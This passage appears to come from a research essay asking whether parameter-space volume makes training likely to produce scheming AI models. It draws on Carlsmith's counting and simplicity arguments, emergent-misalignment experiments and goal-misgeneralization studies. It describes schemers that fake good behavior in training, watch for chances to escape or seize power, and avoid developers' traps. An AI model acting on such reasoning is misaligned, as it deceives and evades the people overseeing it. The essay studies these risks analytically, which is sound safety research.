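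We can draw the weights for the six inputs as six arrows in a plane. In the solutions that matter here, some arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.048. The pentagon's learning coefficient is 7 and the hexagon's is 8.5, because the hexagon needs three more parameters to have the right values, and each adds 1/2.

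The earlier formula for Bayesian weights, exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), gives more weight to the pentagon when data are scarce and to the hexagon when they are plentiful. In theory, the switch happens at around 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, it happened between 600 and 700.

They then trained the model by SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favor the hexagon over the pentagon. Some runs started near a solution with four corners and lasted 225,000 steps. Another 400 runs started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. The loss stayed level for long periods near the known solutions and then dropped suddenly. Each drop led to a solution with lower loss and a higher estimated learning coefficient. The posterior shifts in the same direction when there are more examples. But no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon.

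Chen and colleagues note that regions favored by the posterior may be far apart or separated by high barriers, and that this transition may occur but be very rare. A prediction based only on loss and volume would have picked the hexagon, which is wrong for the runs that reached the pentagon. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary random starts would lead to the hexagon, because Chen and colleagues chose starting points that made the transitions easy to see.

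### How volume can keep a network in place

Real networks also seem to have narrow necks between them, like the one that slowed movement along a valley floor in the earlier example. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained several image networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and found low-loss paths between them with no barrier. But the curvature rose sharply away from the ends of these paths, so the valley was narrower in the middle.

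Noise pushes a network toward the wider parts of a valley, as in the earlier calculation for a valley floor. Di Carlo and colleagues calculate a push twice as strong because they drop a factor of one half when they take the slope. They looked for the effect by placing networks partway along a path and continuing to train them. After every 15 steps of SGD, they moved each network back to the nearest point on the path.

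The networks drifted back toward the nearest end, even along a stretch where the loss rose slightly in that direction. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as we would expect if noise causes the drift. Adam and SGD with momentum produced stronger drift than plain SGD. The measurements cover a few paths found by one search method, so other paths might have wider middles. Di Carlo and colleagues saw a similar rise in curvature along straight lines between related networks, which makes the search method less likely to be the cause of the narrowness.

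For those straight lines, they trained one network for part of a run, copied it, and gave each copy the remaining data in a different order. When they copied it very early, the loss rose along the line between the finished networks. This barrier shrank quickly as they copied the network later in training, and eventually the finished networks appeared to lie in the same low-loss region. The rise in curvature between them persisted at later copying times than the barrier did.

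So image networks seem to settle into a broad region of parameter space early in training, and noise later helps keep them in a smaller part of it. A large region elsewhere may then not affect the rest of the run. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that narrow passages might also keep networks away from solutions that overfit, but they haven't tested this.

### Starting from one pretrained network

Most of this evidence depends on random starting points, but every post-training run begins with the same pretrained weights. The runs differ only in smaller ways, such as the order of the data and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model happens to produce.

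In the copying experiment, image networks ended in the same region after sharing only part of their training. Post-training runs that start from the same pretrained model share all of pretraining, so if language models behave similarly, these runs would tend to end in the same region too. The comparison is imperfect because the copied image networks continued with the same task, while post-training introduces a new one that might move a model to a different region.

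Suppose that 30% of random starts lead to goal A after pretraining and post-training, and 70% lead to goal B. If pretraining already determines which goal will emerge, a developer who repeats only the post-training will get the same goal every time. The developer could not infer the volume of either goal from these results. They would have to repeat the pretraining as well to discover that the other goal was possible, which is very expensive for a large model.

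Within post-training, distance from the pretrained network may matter more than total volume. Suppose we replace training with guess-and-check, adding independent random changes of typical size s to the pretrained weights. Goal A requires a change of 3s in one particular direction, and goal B requires a change of 6s in another. All else being equal, the probability density at A is exp(13.5), or about 730,000, times that at B. If the region around B were 1% wider than the region around A along each of 1,000 directions, it would have about 21,000 times the volume, but B would still be less likely. B might occupy far more of parameter space as a whole, but most of that space is too far from the pretrained weights for random changes of this size to be likely to reach it.

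Reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model in another way, because it can reinforce only behavior that the model produces. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in a billion attempts, it has about a 1% chance of giving it even once in 10 million attempts. Training could still make the answer more common indirectly, by reinforcing related behavior, but if the answer never appears, the amount of parameter space that would produce it has no direct effect.

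Pretraining usually starts from random weights, so volume could affect which concepts and habits a model has when post-training begins. The experiments support this only loosely. Mingard and colleagues compared networks that fit every training example. A language model can't predict all of its training text perfectly, so we would need to compare functions with slightly different losses, and the result would depend on how much those differences counted. The experiments also identified functions by their answers to image, text or arithmetic questions, so they didn't measure whether two models gave the same answers for different reasons.

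Small language models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could pretrain several from different random starts, then post-train each one many times on tasks where two rules earn the same reward. If the choice of rule varied between pretrained models but hardly varied between repeated runs from the same one, pretraining would be determining the rule. If it also varied between repeated runs, researchers could make random changes to the pretrained weights, keep the versions that still earned high reward, and count how many followed each rule. If these proportions were similar to those from the post-training runs, that would support selection by local volume in post-training.

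## Would volume favor a schemer's goals, or any others?

Volume could favor schemers as a group, because so many different goals would lead a model to scheme. But this holds only if the machinery for scheming constrains a network less than a specific goal does, and nobody has measured either constraint. Even if schemers were likely as a group, training that reached equilibrium would almost certainly replace any particular schemer's goal with another one.

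### The simplicity argument

Carlsmith discusses simplicity separately from the counting argument. A great many goals would motivate scheming, and if SGD is biased toward simple algorithms, training can produce a schemer with the simplest of those goals. A training saint must have the goal that its developers reward, however complicated that is. Other things equal, a schemer can therefore probably have a simpler goal.

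Hubinger's version of the argument uses a deliberately crude model in which every network has the same picture of the world and the same planning procedure, and only the contents of a "goal slot" differ. The network with the shortest goal is then the simplest overall. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network itself uses, whereas Hubinger measures the length of an equivalent computer program. Carlsmith's measure is closer to volume, because parameters that an algorithm doesn't use are free to vary.

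The argument is stronger when the rewarded goal is complicated, such as following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way, than when it is simple, such as getting gold coins. Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested that minimizing the error in predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is one reason Hubinger worries less about scheming in pretraining.

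SGD may favor simple functions because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't apply as readily to goals, since a model has no true goal to discover. But a preference for volume would apply to every part of a network, including whatever part encodes the goal.

### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith thinks the saving is very small. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, and that these take up at most 1% of its capacity. Each concept then needs about a million parameters. A schemer that did without one of them would save a millionth of the network.

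In practice a schemer needs the same concepts as the other models, because it uses them to play the training game. It can save parameters only in the part that turns a concept into a goal. Hubinger describes this part as a *pointer*, an instruction to pursue whatever is stored in a certain place. Carlsmith doubts that a pointer to a complicated concept takes more parameters than a pointer to a simple one. Even if it does, a model with 2^50 concepts can give each one a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

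These fractions are a sensible measure if simplicity helps by freeing parameters for other work, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing. But they are misleading for volume, which depends on the number of bits saved, not on their share of the network. Saving 50 bits multiplies the volume by 2^50, or about 10^15, however large the network is. In a Gibbs distribution at T = 0.001, that would offset a loss 0.035 higher.

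Schemers can gain this advantage even if none of their goals is simpler than the training saint's. Suppose that every pointer takes exactly 50 bits, and that half of the 2^50 concepts would motivate scheming. Schemers then have 2^49 possible pointers, while the saint has one. If the rest of the machinery takes up equal volume, schemers as a group are 2^49 times as likely as the saint.

The schemers' advantage shrinks if some concepts are easier to point at than others. Carlsmith, borrowing an image from Daniel Kokotajlo, imagines a numbered database in which low-numbered concepts have shorter pointers. He puts the rewarded goal at location 12,634 as an illustration. If a pointer to location n takes about log₂ n bits, each goal's weight is proportional to 1/n. With 2^50 concepts, the values of 1/n add up to about 35. Even if every other concept would motivate scheming, schemers are then about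 445,000 times as likely as the saint, an advantage of 19 bits instead of 49. If training makes the rewarded concept so prominent that it moves to location 15, the schemers' advantage falls to about 9 bits.

The same weights also predict which goals schemers would have. The simplest concept gets about 3% of the probability, and concepts beyond the first thousand get 79%, so most schemers would want something unrelated to their training. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, and gives the example of a model trained only on gold coins that wants to maximize hydrogen because that is the simplest long-term goal. The usual stories about scheming involve goals closer to the training task, such as getting gold things over all time. If prominence in training does make a concept easier to pursue, that also favors the rewarded goal and reward itself.

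### What scheming costs

Scheming requires extra reasoning. Carlsmith expects that a capable model could fairly easily decide to perform well in training, but checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power could be hard if developers regularly set traps. A schemer that also sabotaged its developers' work in the meantime would have to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer's extra reasoning would use. If a network performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play the training game takes ten of them, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation. A simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters, using the figure for a million-parameter model, so he concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the saving. He calls the calculation hazy. A model might do this reasoning in parallel with its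 other work, or remember the conclusion instead of deriving it each time.

At equilibrium, the comparison also depends on the temperature. If losing 0.1% of its computation raises a model's loss by 0.0001, schemers' odds fall by only about 10% at T = 0.001. A 50-bit advantage in volume would easily outweigh that. The two effects would cancel at about T = 0.000003, and below that the added loss from schemers' reasoning would matter more.

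The machinery for scheming also takes up parameters, and this could be the larger requirement. Fifty bits is about six characters of ordinary text, and a program written from scratch to decide to play the training game and watch for a chance to stop would be much longer. However, a capable model already makes plans and understands a lot about its situation, so only the extra parameters that scheming needs are relevant. Scheming probably adds less compared with a reward-on-the-episode seeker, which also has to understand its training, than compared with a training saint.

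Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that if a schemer stores the conclusion that it should do well in training, SGD might make that conclusion permanent and remove the goal that led to it. A model that tries to do well in training with no further purpose needs neither a long-term goal nor the reasoning that connects such a goal to reward. Such models could therefore occupy a larger volume of parameter space than schemers.

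Carlsmith suspects that the differences in simplicity and computation are both small enough to be lost in the noise, particularly if training has a lot of *slack*, meaning that it doesn't optimize hard enough to respond to small differences. In a Gibbs distribution, though, more noise means a higher temperature, which makes a difference in loss matter less but leaves a difference in volume as important as before. More slack would therefore favor whichever kind of model has more volume.

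This also affects what Carlsmith considers perhaps the strongest single argument against scheming. The argument is that schemers have to do extra reasoning, which counts against them if training ends up with whichever model SGD favors overall, regardless of the path. Full equilibration would make the path irrelevant. But at any temperature above zero, the model SGD favors would depend on volume as well as loss, and volume might favor schemers.

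*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that the extra time scheming takes doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. It predicts that if such a model began training with a short passage of scheming at the start of its reasoning, training would not remove the passage, partly because the model would explore too few alternatives. This prediction assumes that training stays near its starting point, so it isn't evidence that scheming would survive at equilibrium.

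### A likely group with unlikely members

Suppose that a million different goals would motivate scheming, and that the networks with any one of these goals have a total weight of 1, where weight is volume adjusted for any difference in loss. Suppose also that a single non-schemer goal has a weight of 1,000. The total weight is then 1,001,000, so the probability of a schemer is 99.9%. The non-schemer goal is still the most likely single goal, with about one chance in a thousand, compared with about one in a million for each schemer goal.

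Now suppose the machinery for scheming takes 20 extra bits. This divides each schemer's weight by 2^20, or about a million, so their combined weight falls from a million to about 0.95. Schemers then have about 0.1% of the probability. Twenty bits is less than three characters of text, so a small error in estimating how many bits the machinery takes could reverse the conclusion.

Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a group with the simplicity of its members. If any of a thousand people in a town could be the murderer, it takes less evidence to show that the murderer is a man than to show that he is a man with brown hair and a dog, but that doesn't make any particular man a simpler suspect. Similarly, training may be more likely to produce some schemer than a training saint, even if every schemer is more complicated than the saint.

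In the first version of the example, a model wants paperclips and plays the training game to protect that goal. If training continues long enough to reach equilibrium, the model has a 99.9% chance of ending up as a schemer but only about a one-in-a-million chance of still wanting paperclips. Equilibrium would therefore favor scheming in general, but almost every individual schemer would lose its original goal.

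A model that understood this would have less reason to scheme. Hubinger suggests in reply that the model might reason that training could favor its own goal, so it should be the kind of model that performs well in case this is true. Carlsmith answers that a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest has no reason to think this. Training at equilibrium samples from many goals instead of settling on the simplest, so every goal has some chance. In this example, though, the chance is only one in a million, which isn't much of an incentive.

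Some motives for scheming would still apply if the AI's goals changed. Carlsmith lists several, such as wanting AIs to gain power whatever they value, or expecting other AIs to have similar values, but notes that many of them require more specific goals. If only a thousand of the million goals still motivated scheming despite the change, schemers would have the same combined weight as the one non-schemer, and their share would fall to 50% even without a penalty for extra machinery.

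### What counts as one goal?

The example also assumes that we can count goals. Wanting paperclips and wanting red paperclips might be two goals or two versions of one. This matters under the principle of indifference, which gives each goal equal weight, so splitting one goal into two would increase their combined weight. It doesn't matter with parameter volume, because a goal of weight 1 would split into two goals of weight 1/2.

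Bertrand's paradox illustrates this problem with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. The probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random goal" is just as ambiguous until we say how training selects one.

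Goals compatible with human interests may be common among networks that earn high reward, even if they are rare under almost any reasonable way of sampling networks without regard to reward.

Belrose and Pope reject giving all goals equal probability, but their essay also addresses readers who still accept some form of this principle of indifference. In a later comment, Belrose explains that the most plausible way to rescue the counting argument combines *goal realism*, the view that a goal is a real component inside a model that explains the model's behavior, with the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted principle of indifference, which applies only to the most basic explanatory facts. Belrose and Pope attack goal realism to prevent this rescue.

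Their criticism applies more directly to Hubinger's goal slot than to volume itself. If networks had no separate component for goals, we could still sort them by how they would behave if given a real chance to seize power, and compare the volumes of the resulting groups. But we couldn't estimate those volumes by holding the rest of the network fixed and counting the goals that might go in the slot.

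### Parameters that training leaves free

Networks may have a counterpart to the earlier program that read its goal from random bits, and this would give schemers more volume. This is an inference from the definition of volume, not a published result. If a schemer behaves well in training whatever its final goal is, training barely constrains the parameters that encode that goal. A training saint's goal directly determines its behavior, so its parameters have to encode the right goal.

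Suppose that k parameters encode the goal. In a training saint, each must lie within a fraction f of its range. In a schemer, a fraction g of all the settings of these parameters gives some goal that motivates scheming. The schemer also needs machinery that produces good behavior regardless of the goal. If this requires m more parameters, each with the same precision f, then

volume of schemers / volume of saints = g × f^(m − k)

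Let k be 20, f be 1/100 and g be 1/2. If the machinery needs 5 parameters, schemers have 5 × 10^29 times the volume of saints. If it needs 25, they have only 5 × 10^(−11) times as much. Schemers gain only if this machinery needs fewer parameters than the specific goal it replaces, which parallels the result for programs.

The fraction g may also be tiny. If randomly changing one goal parameter has a 10% chance of removing the motivation to scheme, and these chances are independent, g is about 12% for 20 parameters but about 10^(−46) for 1,000. A network may also use the same parameters for other purposes. A model that answers questions about paperclips needs its concept of paperclips whether or not they are part of its goal, so only the link between the concept and the model's motivation is free to vary.

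Models that aren't schemers also have free parameters. For example, training with gold coins doesn't determine how much a model values gold cupcakes, so the parameters that encode its preference for cupcakes can vary. Any model whose training didn't cover every situation has some of this freedom. Volume would favor schemers only if they had more of it than other models.

As earlier sections showed, gradient noise doesn't push a network directly along a path that leaves all of its training behavior unchanged. The free parameters would therefore stay near the values they had when they became free, unless something else moved them. Carlsmith mentions regularization, which includes weight decay, as one thing that could. If the free parameters encoded a schemer's only reason to perform well, weight decay would shrink them until the model's performance began to drop. The result might be a weak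 long-term goal, or a different motive that needs smaller parameters.

### When a narrow lesson has broad effects

The closest evidence about large language models comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on narrow, harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the original experiment, by Betley and colleagues, models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. A model could fit the same data by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before, so it matters why training sometimes leads to the broader solution.

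*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. This doesn't establish that broad misalignment has more volume. If the broad solution tolerated larger random changes to its parameters, that would suggest it occupies a wider region. If it were closer to the pretrained weights, random changes to those weights would be more likely to reach it, even if it occupied no more of parameter space as a whole. Either measurement would describe the area around one solution, not the total volume of all broadly misaligned networks.

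Li and colleagues themselves find that the breadth depends heavily on the data. They trained models from several families on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and tested them on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before training, they measured how far each model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average for the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For untrained models the correlation was only −0.07. The relationship appeared in many layers, but it may look stronger than it is because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer for each model.

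Changing only the format of the data also had a large effect. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training ends up in one large region of generally misaligned networks regardless of the data. If volume plays a part, the relevant volumes must depend on the data or on the route training takes from the original model.

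*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured something closer to volume in one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf looked for directions associated with how reckless or careful the model represents itself as being. If behavior hardly changed along one of these directions, the model's disposition could drift freely, much like the schemer's goal in the previous example.

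Nadaf found no such freedom along the directions in parameter space that he linked to misalignment. The loss rose as the distance to the power 2.001, practically the same as for random directions. The same method gave an exponent of 4.00 on an artificial example with a flat direction, so it could have detected one. Each direction linked to misalignment adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, the same as any ordinary direction. The total curvature of these directions was also about seven times that of a matched random set, which means that the region around the original model is narrower along them. A secondary estimate based on volume gave a ratio of about ten, but Nadaf calculated the two sides of the ratio at different settings and gives it less weight.

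These measurements describe the region around the original, aligned model. They count against the idea that the model's disposition is an unconstrained parameter, but they don't show whether aligned or misaligned networks occupy more volume overall. They also cover only eight misalignment directions, in a model with billions of parameters.

Nadaf's other experiments suggest that the starting model has a large influence. When he removed the corresponding directions from the model's internal activity throughout training on harmful data, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model that had never received the harmful training raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. The removal also eliminated the narrow behavior that the training was meant to teach, so it may have done more than block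 the broad solution. Still, training seems to have used a structure that was already in the model, and training can settle on an easily reached structure even if it occupies little of parameter space.

Nadaf also found that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had changed in nearly the same internal direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Li and colleagues likewise found high similarity between models trained on advice, but almost none between a model trained on medical advice and one trained on insecure code, where it averaged −0.04. Agreement among advice datasets is therefore weak evidence that all harmful data would produce the same misaligned solution.

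*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that different learning-rate schedules did not produce meaningfully different outcomes. As the researchers tested models on more samples, the differences between runs shrank. The runs may all have reached the same low-loss region, or different regions that produce similar misalignment. A large region would explain the similar outcomes, but so would starting every run from the same pretrained model.

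*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how a 7-billion-parameter model changes as its parameters move in the direction that training on insecure code pushes them. The model stayed capable over a wide range in that direction but safe only over a narrow one. If, for example, it stayed capable for five units of distance and safe for one, four fifths of the capable networks along that line would be unsafe. But a single direction is very little evidence about volume, because the result could be reversed in millions of others.

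### Goals that depend on earlier training

Some studies deal with goals more directly by examining *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model performs well in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to reach colored shapes in mazes. Some networks trained on one target for 3 million steps, and others trained for a further 3 million steps on a second, different target. Brown and Young then had each network choose between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

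Training did not determine these preferences, because the networks had never had to choose between rewarded objects. Even so, the preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects a network would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The preferences usually depended more on shape than color, although either would have identified the target equally well when it was the only object in the maze. This could result from a difference in volume, which Brown and Young did not measure, or from a difference in how quickly networks learn about shapes and colors.

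They do have a simple model of how the preferences develop, which doesn't involve volume. Each feature has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a target changes these values by the smallest amount that brings the target up to a fixed level. (Their full model also lets some features learn faster than others and lets value spill over between features.)

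Suppose all values start at zero and the fixed level is 4. Training on a red cross sets red to 2 and cross to 2. In a second stage, the target is a red diamond, which is already worth 2 because it is red. Training adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond, so red is now 3, cross 2 and diamond 1. The red diamond is now worth the required 4, but a red cross is worth 5. In a network trained only on the red diamond, a red cross would be worth 2. Both networks would pursue the red diamond equally well if it were the only object in the maze, but they would choose differently if a red cross were also there.

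The experiments showed the same kind of persistence. Features from the first target kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second target didn't share them. A version of the model that used only the last stage predicted preferences less accurately than one that used the whole history. If the second stage had reached an equilibrium of its own, the first stage would have made no difference. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order mattered less. Brown and Young trained each network from only one random seed, so they couldn't separate the effect of training history from chance as cleanly as they could have with repeated runs.

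The training objective also affects whether two goals are tied. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two objectives. The usual one maximizes average reward over all training situations. The alternative minimizes the worst expected *regret*, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a situation and the model's reward. The paper shows that a model pursuing the wrong goal can still approximately maximize average reward, but can't approximately minimize the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization, although they didn't always find the ideal solution.

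Using worst-case regret as the loss in the Gibbs formula, instead of average reward, could make volume matter much less. Suppose a model with a wrong goal loses one unit of reward in one situation out of 10,000. Its average reward is lower by only 0.0001, so at T = 0.001 it keeps about 90% of the weight it would have had in an exact tie, and volume largely decides the outcome. If the loss were instead its worst-case regret, which is 1, its weight would fall by a factor of exp(1,000), or about 10^434. This protection works only if some training situation exposes the wrong goal. A schemer that behaved perfectly in all of them would have no regret to penalize.

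### Measuring volume by goal

No published work appears to compare the parameter volumes of networks with different goals. The closest measurement is Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of normal and poisoned image networks, neither of which had goals in the sense that matters here.

Agents like those of Brown and Young would be a practical place to start, because their preferences can be measured and they have 4.8 million parameters, not many more than those image networks. Researchers could train several agents to perform equally well in the same mazes, choose pairs whose preferences differ in new mazes, and estimate the volume of parameter space around each agent. The estimate should include only parameter settings that keep the agent's behavior similar in both the old and new mazes. Otherwise, the same neighborhood might include both preferences.

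They could also use a method that Scherlis and Belrose suggest for future work, called *thermodynamic integration*. Let D be the difference in behavior between a network and the agent under study, and let Z(β) be the average of exp(−βD) over the starting distribution. Z(β) acts as a volume with soft edges, because networks with D well below 1/β count almost fully and those far above it hardly count. Its logarithm is

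ln Z(β) = −∫₀^β ⟨D⟩_b db

where ⟨D⟩_b is the average of D when networks have weights proportional to exp(−bD) under the starting distribution. Researchers could estimate these averages by running Welling and Teh's noisy training method at a series of values of b. Each run would have to reach equilibrium, however, so barriers and narrow passages could bias the result. To compare schemers with non-schemers as groups, researchers would also need to estimate how many separate regions each group occupies.
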